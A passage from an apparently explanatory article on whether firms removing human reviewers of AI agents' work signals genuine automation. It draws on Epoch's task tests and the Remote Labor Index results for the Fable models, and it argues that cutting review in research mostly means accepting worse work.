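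The tests also suggest that 20 percent is too high a starting estimate for open-ended research. If an outsider starts at 5 percent, a reviewer cut at a healthy firm raises the estimate only to 15 percent, and a good year afterwards raises it to 41 percent. So the same announcement should persuade people less when it is about research than when it is about simple refunds.

But counting reviewer cuts would miss some of the substitution at Epoch. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. This substitution happened one task at a time without anyone having to leave, and Epoch was still hiring in October, including in research and design.

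Another test shows how quickly the starting estimate can go out of date. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, and human judges compare the results with a professional's work. When the index began, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026, and stronger models have come out since. A client who accepted all of Fable 5's projects unseen would still have received work below the professional's standard about five times in six, so someone had to review the projects to find the good ones.

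Neither test covers the routine, repetitive work that companies usually hand to agents first. An agent that can't design a publishable experiment may still settle refunds well, and a firm may reasonably accept less than Epoch's standard if mistakes do little harm. For research like Epoch's, however, a company that removed its reviewers in November 2026 was more likely to be accepting worse work than to have found an agent that didn't need review.
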